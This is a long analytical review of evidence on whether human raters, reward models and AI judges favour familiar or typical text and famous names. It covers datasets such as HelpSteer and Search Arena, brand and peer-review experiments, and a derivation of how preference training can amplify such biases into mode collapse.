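Zhang and colleagues ran a second, simpler test to see whether the bias extends beyond HelpSteer. They took 2,500 preference pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one under a base model. If typicality and preference were unrelated, the rate would be about 50%. Across five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4 to 12 points above chance, but several of their figures for one dataset are less than 4 points above it. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest figure is compatible with no effect.

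People supplied the judgments in only two of the four datasets. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Skywork Preference combines several kinds of label. High rates in those two are weak evidence of human taste, and there is some reason to think that they overstate people's preference for typical text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared users' votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, with AI judges' verdicts on the same pairs. The verdicts of four of the first six AI judges shifted more with perplexity than the human votes did, and so did those of all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested later. They couldn't test GPT-4 because they had no access to its probabilities.

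The two human datasets also have problems. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness in its dataset, the successor to HelpSteer, so the preferred answer is usually the more correct one. This test doesn't match answers on correctness, and a base model may well assign higher probability to correct text. The other human dataset, TL;DR, contains judgments on summaries and had the lowest rates of the four datasets.

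An earlier study is close to an independent check. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training teaches models to give preferred answers a higher probability. As a baseline, they made the same count for models before such training, using 1,000 pairs from each dataset. The table gives the range across base models for both studies. Chen and colleagues' figures use the average probability per token.

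| Dataset | Source of the judgments | Preferred answer more probable | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | People | 51.6–56.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2–60.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5–60.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Skywork Preference | Hybrid | 58.8–61.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF, test part | Crowdworkers | 49.9–52.9% | Chen and colleagues |
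| Anthropic HH-RLHF, training part | Crowdworkers | 52.7–54.4% | Chen and colleagues |
| AlpacaFarm validation | People | 49.8–53.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test part | Reddit votes | 40.6–44.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training part | Reddit votes | 56.3–58.1% | Chen and colleagues |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so most of the figures for HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm are hard to distinguish from chance. In the Reddit data, the preferred comment was the *less* typical one in the test split and the more typical one in the training split. A general human taste for typical text should not change direction between two splits of the same dataset. However, Reddit votes are a poor model of a rater's work because they come from readers of a discussion and depend partly on when each comment appeared.

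The choice of measure matters even more. When Chen and colleagues used the probability of the whole answer, as in the equation for reward, every base model's rate fell below 50% on every dataset in the table that they tested with pairs (40–42% on AlpacaFarm, for example). Each extra token lowers an answer's total probability, and preferred answers tend to be longer, so these low rates probably reflect length more than a dislike of typical text. Zhang and colleagues say that their count compares likelihoods, but they don't specify whether they divided by length.

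Even a rate well above 50% could mean either that people like typical text or that base models have learned from their training data what a good answer looks like. The version of the paper that Zhang and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, presents the same percentages as evidence that base models already lean toward what people prefer. Chen and colleagues also tested a synthetic dataset of model-written pairs, where human taste is an unlikely explanation. Base models still gave the preferred answer the higher probability per token in 82–94% of those pairs, so typicality can evidently track whatever separates a good answer from a bad one.

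The simple counts can't rule out a typicality bias either. None of them controls for quality, and a preference for typical wording could be offset if typical answers also tended to be shorter or vaguer. The counts do weaken the claim that the bias is pervasive, but the claim still appears in later work. Zhang and colleagues repeated it, without a new measurement, in the abstract of the version they presented at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites the preference for more probable answers as an established finding.

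### What the ratings establish

Among HelpSteer answers with equal correctness ratings but different helpfulness ratings, the more typical one tended to be rated more helpful. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, holds under two base models and is large enough to matter, but its cause is much less certain. Familiarity and better writing are both reasonable explanations, and the same public dataset contains data that would help separate them. Until someone adjusts for those data, 0.57 is best read as the combined effect of familiarity and any unmeasured quality that accompanies it. If typical answers are better written, the effect of familiarity alone is smaller than 0.57.

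The evidence that raters in general reward typical text is weaker still. Outside the HelpSteer family, the human preference datasets show a small tilt toward typical text, no clear tilt, or one that changes direction with the sample. A developer who trained a reward model on HelpSteer would have good reason to expect it to favour probable text, whatever the cause, but would have to measure the tilt again when using different raters or better-written answers than those from NVIDIA's 2023 model.

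## Do raters reward famous names and mainstream sources?

The HelpSteer result concerns typical wording, so it can't show whether raters favour famous names. The best-controlled evidence on names comes from studies outside AI, in which researchers changed only the name attached to a product or text and recorded how people's judgments changed.

### A known brand and a Nobel laureate

Hoyer and Brown (1990) had people choose among three jars of peanut butter over several rounds, tasting whichever they picked. Decision Science News' *Recognition can be stronger than perception* gives the main figures. A pre-test had shown that one peanut butter was clearly better than another. When people didn't know which was which, 59% picked the better one, against the 33% expected from guessing. A second group saw one nationally known brand and two unfamiliar ones. When the better peanut butter was in an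 unfamiliar brand's jar, 20% chose it and 73% chose the known brand. When all three jars held the same peanut butter, 75% chose the known brand.

The 75% is familiarity bias in the strict sense, because quality was equal. The 73% is more striking, because people chose the known brand almost as often even when an unknown brand had the better product. But people tasted only what they picked, so some who chose the known brand may never have tried the better one, whereas a rater sees both answers.

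*Brand awareness effects on consumer decision making* (Macdonald and Sharp, 2000) repeated the experiment with a similar product and a larger sample that included experienced buyers. Participants again overwhelmingly preferred the known brand, despite differences in quality and price. They also decided faster and sampled fewer brands than people who had no known brand to choose. However, Macdonald and Sharp found little support for the original finding that people without a known brand more often ended up with the better product.

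Blind taste tests can weaken shoppers' preference for national brands. In *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, shoppers predicted that they would seldom choose a store's own brand over the leading national one in a blind test, but an overwhelming majority chose the store brand. The following week, the store brands' market share rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 8%, though about half of the gain later faded.

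An author's name can also sway experts who have the full text. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) had the editor of a finance journal invite 3,299 researchers to review a manuscript. It was written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. Each reviewer saw only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. The paper hadn't been posted online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it. The table covers the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author, so the name can't have influenced who agreed to review.

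| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiou Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Vernon Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

In a random pair of reports, one from the Smith group and one from the Inoua group, Smith's has the more favorable recommendation about 67% of the time and Inoua's about 10%, and the rest are ties. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks on all six of the publisher's standard questions, including on things they could see for themselves, such as whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues compare this to the halo effect, in which people extend a good impression of what they know to what they don't know.

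The evidence that reviewers favor a famous author is stronger than the evidence that they penalize an unknown one. Reviewers who agreed to review after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were milder. When Huber and colleagues accounted for this self-selection, they no longer found a significant difference between the paper under his name and the anonymous version. The experiment also used only one manuscript and two names. Reviewers may have inferred national or ethnic origin from the names, which could explain part of Inoua's penalty but is unlikely to explain Smith's advantage over an anonymous paper.

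Weaker signals of status seem to affect ratings much less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* describes an experiment in which 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rated abstracts. The researchers varied the status of the author's country and university and found only weak evidence of bias. A prestigious university is a weaker sign of a paper's quality than a Nobel prize, so the two results are compatible, but an effect as large as the one for Smith is probably unusual.

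In these experiments, the name labels the thing people are judging. In preference data, the name usually appears inside the answer being judged, as when a chatbot recommends a famous film. The title can help only if the rater's good opinion of the film carries over to the answer. A cited source is closer to the peer-review case, because it is meant to support the text around it.

### Cited sources in users' votes

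The users who voted in Search Arena could see which sources each answer cited. They leaned slightly toward answers that cited technical sites, community platforms and social media, and away from answers that cited Wikipedia. At face value, this is the opposite of a preference for mainstream sources.

But Miroyan and colleagues grouped websites by type, not by fame. Several of their categories include some of the best-known sites on the web, with Reddit and Quora under community, GitHub and Microsoft under technical, and TikTok and Facebook under social media. Their US news category includes both the *New York Times* and *Breitbart*, while a specialist's little-known website would usually fall into "other". The comparison therefore can't show whether users prefer famous sources to obscure ones of the same type.

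The number of citations mattered more than their type. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival won about 55% of the time, other things equal (coefficient 0.209). For about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model check whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations helped an answer about as much as supporting ones (0.273 against 0.285), and contradicting ones had no significant effect. The irrelevant pages were often on a related topic, so users would have had to read them closely to notice that they didn't support the claim. A famous name ought to help most with users who don't open the links, because they see little more than the name of the source.

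These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better researched. But experimental evidence suggests that citations can raise trust by themselves. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, reports that in Li and Aral's experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people trusted answers more with citations added, whether or not those citations were valid or relevant.

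Not all raters reward citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that both the number of citations and mismatched citations had strongly negative effects on human judges' preferences. These judges could differ from other raters because of who they were or what they had asked, but the result casts doubt on a general preference for well-referenced answers.

Yang used the Search Arena data to test whether users' votes were related to which news outlets the answers cited. The analysis covered 1,534 comparisons in which both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Each outlet had a quality score, which combined ratings from fact-checkers and organisations such as NewsGuard, and a political score based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared it on Twitter. After adjusting for answer length and the number of citations, Yang found no significant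 relation between users' votes and either the quality or the political leaning of the outlets.

This is evidence against a strong preference for reputable news, but the test could easily miss a modest one. With 1,534 comparisons, the margin of error on each coefficient is at least 0.1, larger than any of the effects Miroyan and colleagues found for types of source. The cited outlets also varied little in quality, because 90–96% of the news citations, depending on the company, went to outlets rated high-quality. Right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2%, so the political comparison was mostly between left-leaning outlets and the centre.

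Yang didn't adjust for which model wrote each answer, which could have hidden a real preference for high-quality outlets. OpenAI's models cited these outlets most often but finished at the bottom of Search Arena's ranking. If users liked the sources but disliked the answers for other reasons, the two effects would tend to cancel. Miroyan and colleagues estimated each model's strength along with the effects of its sources, but the two are hard to separate because models from the same company tend to cite the same kinds of site.

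Quality is also different from prominence. The news site that Google's models cited most was indiatimes.com, which is very popular in India but counts as low-quality in the ratings Yang used. A user who trusted any outlet she had heard of would reward both Reuters and indiatimes.com, and an analysis of quality wouldn't detect her preference for familiar outlets.

### Fame, accuracy and ease of checking

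Even a strong correlation between fame and votes would be weak evidence of bias, because models tend to be more accurate about famous things. Suppose 10% of answers about *Groundhog Day* contain an error, compared with 30% of answers about *Mirror for a Hero*. Raters who care only about accuracy choose the error-free answer when only one has an error, and otherwise choose at random, so they pick the *Groundhog Day* answer 60% of the time. Raters biased toward famous films could produce the same figure when the answers are equally accurate. In both cases, a reward model would learn the same advantage of about 0.4 for the famous film.

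*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives some support to the idea that models are more accurate about famous names. It tested models on 2,925 questions about scientists and measured each scientist's fame by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. Every model did better when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, whereas a model that simply guessed the more famous name would do worst on those questions. One version of Claude hallucinated on 17.4% of them, against 34.2% of the others, and one version of GPT on 8.2% against 13.5%. The models have probably learned enough about famous scientists to rule them out. Identifying a scientist is a much narrower task than writing a recommendation, though, so these figures can't show how large the gap in accuracy is in ordinary answers.

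How easily the rater can check an answer can also push her vote in either direction. Suppose she has seen *Groundhog Day* but not the other film, so she can spot errors only in the answer about *Groundhog Day*. She rejects that answer in the 10% of cases where it contains an error, and otherwise chooses at random. The famous film then wins only 45% of the time, even though the answers about it are more accurate. But she can also confirm what an answer gets right about a film she knows, and she may distrust an answer she can't check, so her votes could instead favor the famous film.

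Zhang and colleagues, in studying typicality, matched pairs on raters' own correctness scores. Doing the same here wouldn't solve this problem, because a rater who can't check the claims about an obscure film can't reliably score them for correctness either.

Ordinary votes also include few comparisons between a famous name and an obscure one. Someone who asks about *Groundhog Day* gets two answers about *Groundhog Day*, so fame varies much more between questions than between the two answers to one question. Only requests that leave the choice open, such as requests for recommendations, regularly produce such comparisons. Users also ask mainly about well-known things. When Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model classify a sample of 100 Search Arena prompts, it marked 75% as focused on mainstream topics, products or services.

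### Changing only the name

No published study appears to have asked raters to compare equally good chatbot answers that differ only in how famous the names in them are. Such a test would be fairly easy for citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* describes an experiment on AI judges in which researchers changed only the reference list below an answer. They replaced publication years, scrambled the words in titles or reassigned the links. Researchers could use the same method with human raters, replacing a national newspaper with a little-known outlet that reported the same facts.

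Rewriting an answer can isolate a feature that runs through the whole text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers that differed in a single feature, such as structure, jargon or vagueness, to compare people's preferences with those of reward models. It did not test fame, which is harder to isolate because a famous film and an obscure one might differ in appeal for other reasons.

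Researchers could avoid this problem by changing the raters' familiarity while keeping the films the same. A few days before the comparison, they could show a random half of the raters the title *Mirror for a Hero* several times in an unrelated task, much as Zajonc did with invented words. Both groups would then compare the same two answers, and any difference in their votes beyond chance would come from the exposure. This would capture only part of fame, since raters wouldn't learn from a few exposures that millions of people liked the film. Comparing Russian raters with American ones would come closer to real fame, but the Russian raters might also know whether the film is good.

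Following the peer-review experiment, a study could add an answer that describes a film without naming it. Comparisons with that answer would show whether raters reward the famous title or mark down the unknown one. The recognition heuristic is also a reason to ask each rater afterwards which titles she had heard of, because a famous film may be new to her.

Researchers could also tell some raters that both films exist and both descriptions are accurate. If the preference for *Groundhog Day* disappeared in that group, the other raters had probably been guarding against invented titles or mistakes. If it remained, a liking for the familiar would be a better explanation.

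Researchers could measure how much quality raters will give up for a famous name by making the *Groundhog Day* answer worse in small steps until raters switch to the other one. The flaws should be ones any careful reader can catch, such as a contradiction between two sentences, so that knowing the film gives no advantage. Hoyer and Brown's experiment had only one such step, from peanut butters of equal quality to a better one in the jar of an unknown brand.

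If raters picked the famous name 60% of the time, about 200 independent choices would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Detecting a rate of only 52%, which would be similar to the effects of source type in Search Arena, would take about 4,900 choices. Researchers should spread those choices over many pairs of names, because with a single pair, any other difference between the two names could look like an effect of fame.

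## What reward models and AI judges learn about familiarity

In RLHF, raters' choices affect the language model only through the reward model, so what the reward model learns from those choices matters as much as the choices themselves. A reward model can learn to favour familiar answers from raters who chose them more often, or it can inherit the preference from its base model. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model already trained on a large amount of text, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score, and training the result on preference data. The original model already assigns higher probability to common words and much-discussed films, and some of that tendency may carry over into the scores.

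If a reward model's preference for famous names comes from the base model, using unbiased raters may not remove it. Training corrects a reward model where it mispredicts the raters' choices. Ordinary preference data contain few comparisons between a famous name and an obscure one, so an inherited preference for *Groundhog Day* would rarely cause a misprediction and could survive training.

### Scores for common words

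Christian and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to common words. They used ten open reward models, four based on Google's Gemma 2 and six on versions of Meta's Llama 3. Nine of the ten were in the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. They did the same for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. For each model and prompt, they then ran a regression to test whether scores rose with a word's frequency in English.

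The table shows how many of the ten models had a positive and statistically significant slope (p < 0.05). The last column gives the same count for regressions that also controlled for sentiment (how positive or negative each word is).

| Prompt | Word frequency alone | Adjusted for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| "Best thing ever" | 10 | 2 |
| "Greatest thing ever" | 8 | 5 |
| "Worst thing ever" | 7 | 8 |

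The adjustment matters because positive words are more common in English than negative ones. Positive words suit "best", so common words would tend to score well there even if frequency had no effect. Negative words suit "worst" and tend to be rarer, so the unadjusted figures there understate any preference for common words. Sentiment explains most of the result for "best". The eight models that still favour common words under "worst" are the strongest evidence that frequency has an effect of its own.

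That effect may be small, since the counts show how many slopes were significant but not how steep they were. It also seems sensitive to wording, because it appeared in two models with "best" and five with "greatest", though the words mean nearly the same thing. The regressions that adjusted for sentiment probably had less data, since lists of words rated for sentiment usually cover only a few thousand words, and some slopes may have lost significance for that reason alone. By chance, only about one slope in forty would be both positive and significant, so even two out of ten is more than expected. But the ten models share base models, developers and training data, so they aren't ten independent tests.

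A common word may also be a better answer, because a one-word reply is useless to someone who doesn't know it. The tendency has clear exceptions. One Gemma-based model ranked "felicity" second among all tokens for "greatest", with "sonder", a word a writer invented in 2012, close behind.

Christian and colleagues compare the result to the mere exposure effect in people and suspect that the bias carries over from the base model. If so, it carries over only partly. They found that the Gemma base models' most probable answers to the same question included "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate", but none of these was a top answer for the reward models. The bias could also come partly or entirely from the raters. To find out, someone would have to check whether common words are more frequent in the chosen answers of the preference data.

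### Reward models against 1.8 million votes

The same researchers compared the ten reward models with votes from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia, with pictures, and asks which they rank higher. The data contained 1,805,124 comparisons by 12,515 users, covering more than 7,000 people, things and ideas. The researchers ranked the items from these votes and had each reward model score the same items as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

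The average correlation between a reward model's ranking and the voters' was 0.29 (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones). This means that a reward model and the voters put two items in the same order about 65% of the time. Two reward models agreed about 78% of the time (τ = 0.55), so the reward models have something in common that the voters lack. This difference could come from the models' base models or preference data, or from the voters having seen pictures.

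A preference for the familiar doesn't seem to be the main difference between the voters and the reward models. Voters ranked the everyday word "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320th. "Computer", also an everyday word, was about 95th for voters and 1,352nd for the models. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another's top-ranked answer was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and mathematics.

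EloEverything's visitors chose to take part and aren't the raters whose judgments trained these models, so their votes can't show whether the models distorted their training data. But the site would allow a good test of prominence bias, because its items include many people and every item has a Wikipedia page. Researchers could use page views as a rough measure of fame and check whether reward models rank the most-viewed subjects higher than voters do.

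### What survives from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of inheritance in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They studied how the same ten reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", and words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". Across 27 positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The underlying language models differed in the same way even before any instruction or preference training, with Llama giving relatively high probability to the achievement words and Gemma to the relationship words.

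Different developers could have used different preference data, so the researchers also trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed the same. In runs of different sizes, the Llama and Gemma models became close only with around 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built from Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

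Another team's reward models still showed a clear gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and may also have preserved its values.

These experiments show that a base model's probabilities can influence a reward model's scores and that a normal amount of preference data may not erase this influence. But the experiments concern values, and their method would probably miss a bias toward the familiar, because comparing Llama with Gemma reveals only their differences, and nearly all base models give common words and famous names high probability. More preference data might not help in the same way, because if raters also prefer common words, their choices would strengthen the inherited tendency.

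Researchers could test this more directly by measuring the slope for word frequency in the released snapshots of these reward models, which were saved at intervals during training. A slope that starts steep and then flattens would suggest that the bias comes from the base model, while one that grows would suggest that it comes from the preference data.

### Does a reward model exaggerate its data?

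A reward model could also learn a slight preference from raters and make it stronger. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested for this using stylistic features such as length, list formatting and jargon. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. Four reward models scored about 100 such pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair. All four models had been trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork, so the researchers could also check how often answers with the feature had won there.

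Reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people did in 33.7%. Reward models preferred the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did in 20.9%. Both gaps are about 26 points, far larger than the margin of error on the human figures, which is roughly 8 to 10 points. Averaged over five features, a reward model tended to prefer responses with more of the feature (r = 0.36), while people slightly tended to prefer those with less (r = −0.12).

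The paper concludes that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in their training data, but the figures for jargon suggest a somewhat different explanation. When only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time. The reward models preferred jargon less often than that in the rewritten pairs, so they did not amplify this pattern. In ordinary answers, technical terms may come with real expertise, and raters may have been rewarding the expertise. The reward models then kept rewarding jargon in pairs where it was the only difference, while people mostly disliked it.

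In the rewritten pairs, the reward models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time, and people preferred them about as often. Answers with lists won only 65.5% of the time in the training data, which makes the models seem to exaggerate the preference, but other differences between answers had probably partly hidden it there.

Typical wording could affect reward models the way jargon seems to. Suppose HelpSteer's raters cared only about clear writing, but the clearer answers were also more typical. A reward model trained on their ratings could learn to reward typicality itself, and would then score an unusual answer lower even if it was just as clear. It is uncertain why the raters preferred typical answers, but the reward model could be biased toward them even if the raters didn't value typicality itself.

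Further training can weaken the habit. The researchers retrained the reward models on about 1,000 additional pairs, most of them made so that a jargon-filled answer lost. This cut the preference for jargon by 26 points, to about the human level. The preference for longer answers fell by 15 points after similar training, although the models' agreement with people on individual pairs barely improved. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* treats the Skywork labels as human choices, but the collection mixes several kinds of label, so some of what the reward models learned may have come from other AI models.

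### AI judges and predictable text

Because an AI judge is a language model, researchers can measure how familiar a text is to the judge. They usually report this as perplexity, which is low for predictable text.

Interest in perplexity grew out of a different problem, the tendency of AI judges to favour their own answers. In 2024, Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with users' votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with users 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's answer.

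Wataoka and colleagues suggested that AI judges favour their own text because they find it predictable, and that they favour predictable text in general. If so, a judge should treat equally predictable answers alike, whoever wrote them. For four of the six models the researchers could test, whether the judge had written one of the answers made little difference. But the tested models were small ones from 2023, and didn't include GPT-4, which had shown the strongest self-preference.

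Later studies give stronger support to the claim that AI judges favour predictable text than to the claim that this preference explains why they favour their own text.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 verdicts using four families of open models as both judges and writers. No model judged its own answers. The researchers compared, for example, how much support a Qwen model's answers got from a Qwen judge and from the other judges. Every judge saw the same answers, so answer quality couldn't explain a difference. On average, a judge from the same family gave 6.7 percentage points more support. Those answers were also much more predictable to that judge, which gave each token about twice the probability it gave tokens in answers from other families.

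When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, the advantage of answers from the judge's own model family shrank by 61%. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable had about 15% better odds of winning, which would shift an even contest to roughly 54 to 46. They describe the 61% as a statistical association and don't claim that predictability causes the favouritism. Models from one family may share habits of formatting or hedging that make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more likely to win. The effect could also be larger than measured, because the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed when they swapped the order of the answers. This happened in 55.4% of pairs and would hide some real preferences.

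Results are mixed on whether predictability fully explains self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges decide whether answers met specific requirements, some of which a computer program could check. They divided the rate at which a judge passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 means self-preference. If predictability were the whole explanation, the ratio should be about 1 among answers that a judge finds similarly predictable. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, it was 1.48 for programming problems, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for following simple instructions. Only the programming result is clearly inconsistent with Wataoka and colleagues' explanation, and even there the judge's own answers may still be the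 most predictable within that quarter.

Pombal and colleagues also asked the judges which answers they had written. On the programming problems, the ratio for a judge's own answers was 1.88 when it identified them as its own and 0.72 when it didn't. The difference was much smaller on the other two tasks.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a judge on answers in different languages. The judge tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was modest (about −0.3 to −0.4). With the difference in perplexity held constant, it was still more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. English dominates the training data of most language models, so this could be a kind of familiarity that perplexity doesn't measure.

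AI judges' preference for predictable text therefore looks real but moderate. It is also specific to the judge, because text that is predictable to Qwen may be less predictable to Llama or to a human reader. A developer who collects preference data from a single AI judge may be training on a preference for whatever is familiar to that model. These studies provide little evidence about famous names, because a film's title has only a small effect on the perplexity of a whole answer. The next section covers whether judges acquire the preference for predictable text from pretraining or from later training.

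### Typical pictures that don't fit the request

A test with pictures more closely resembles the choice between a famous film and an obscure one. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, studied programs that score how well a generated picture matches a request. One request was for an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The picture that met the request showed a cockroach and one branch. The other showed a cat, a more typical animal, but got the branch wrong. In every pair, the less typical picture met the request and the more typical one got one detail wrong. The pairs covered animals, objects and social stereotypes.

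The table shows how often each scorer, and the majority of human judges, favoured the correct picture.

| Scorer | Trained on human preferences between pictures | Animals | Stereotypes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | No | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| BLIPv2Score | No | 33% | 39% | 43% |
| PickScore | Yes | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| HPSv2 | Yes | 25% | 38% | 38% |
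| ImageReward | Yes | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-5 | AI judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |

A scorer that couldn't count branches and wasn't influenced by typicality would be right about half the time. Several of these were right only a quarter to a third of the time, so something about the wrong pictures must have raised their scores. Typicality is the obvious candidate, since the two sets of pictures scored almost the same on automatic measures of image quality. The familiar option was preferred even though it was worse, as with the peanut butter in the well-known jar.

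GPT-5's results are harder to interpret because it rated each picture separately on a four-point scale, and Roy and colleagues counted equal ratings as failures. GPT-5 may often have given both pictures the same rating, which would mean that it failed to notice the incorrect detail, not that it preferred typical animals.

Instructions also complicate the comparison with people. Roy and colleagues told their six human judges, all with postgraduate training, not to prefer a picture for being common or typical. GPT-5 got instructions with a similar aim, but scorers like CLIPScore can't take such instructions. The human results show that people can largely ignore typicality when asked to. Ordinary raters aren't asked to, so they might choose the typical picture more often.

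In this study, training on human preferences doesn't seem to have created the scorers' bias toward typical pictures. CLIPScore uses a model trained to match pictures with captions, without any human preference judgments. PickScore and HPSv2 start from models of the same type and add training on people's choices between pictures, yet they did about as badly. ImageReward, which also has preference training, did better than BLIPv2Score, which comes from a similar model but has none. These results fit the idea that scorers get the bias from pretraining, although the models also differ in size and other details.

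Roy and colleagues then trained their own scorer on 12,000 such pairs, and it picked the correct picture 91–98% of the time. But in every pair the correct picture was also the less typical one, so the scorer could have done well just by learning to prefer unusual animals.

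## How preference training can amplify a taste for typical text

With a small KL coefficient, a model trained on votes for *Groundhog Day* can name the film more often than the raters chose it. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to typical text, arguing that a modest preference for it in the data becomes a strong one in the trained model. They argue that this is a central cause of mode collapse, in which a model's output narrows to a few answers even though many good ones exist.

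Mode collapse can be severe. In one example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same joke every time. In another, a model asked repeatedly to name a US state answered California 95% of the time and Texas in nearly all the other cases.

### From a small bias to a sharper distribution

The derivation starts from the best possible policy under the RLHF objective, the exact solution that DPO also uses:

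π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy π, the objective falls short of β log Z by exactly β × KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other policy can do as well as π*.

Zhang and colleagues then insert their biased reward, r_true + α log π_ref + ε, where α is the typicality weight. Inside the exponential, the typicality bonus turns into a power of the starting probability:

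exp( (α/β) log π_ref(y|x) ) = π_ref(y|x)^(α/β)

The formula already contains π_ref once, so the exponents add up to 1 + α/β. The noise ε cancels, which leaves:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1, and equally useful answers keep the proportions they had in the starting model. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already most common.

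Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing these by their sum gives the trained model's probabilities, about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most common joke has become more likely and the other two less likely, although no rater thought it was funnier. A smaller β or a larger α would push the model further toward telling only the first joke.

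In this account, the bias is in the raters' choices, so even a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would reproduce it.

### How the effect depends on length

Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 from the HelpSteer ratings, and 0.1 is a common value of β in DPO. Substituting these values directly into the formula gives γ = 6.7, and the first joke would then make up 97% of the answers.

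But 0.57 is a per-token estimate, and it has to be converted before it goes into a formula for whole answers. Zhang and colleagues don't do this in their derivation, but the conversion is short. The average is the total divided by the number of tokens L, so for answers of equal length the exponent becomes:

γ = 1 + α / (Lβ)

The table applies this to the three jokes, with α = 0.57 and β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues report none of these figures.

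| Case | γ | First joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typicality bias | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Jokes of 200 tokens | 1.03 | 50.5% | 29.8% | 19.7% |
| Jokes of 5 tokens | 2.1 | 67.8% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Without converting the units | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The sharpening almost disappears for long jokes, but an exponent of 1.03 isn't always harmless. If a model tells one 200-token joke 50% of the time and another 20% of the time, their average log-probabilities per token differ by less than 0.005, so the jokes are almost equally typical by this measure. Ordinary answers to the same prompt differ far more. In HelpSteer, a gap of one standard deviation was about 0.6 per token, and it multiplied the more typical answer's odds of winning by 1.42. For two such answers, the best policy at β = 1 would multiply the starting model's odds of giving the more typical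 one by the same factor. At β = 0.1, it would multiply them by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33, whatever the answers' length.

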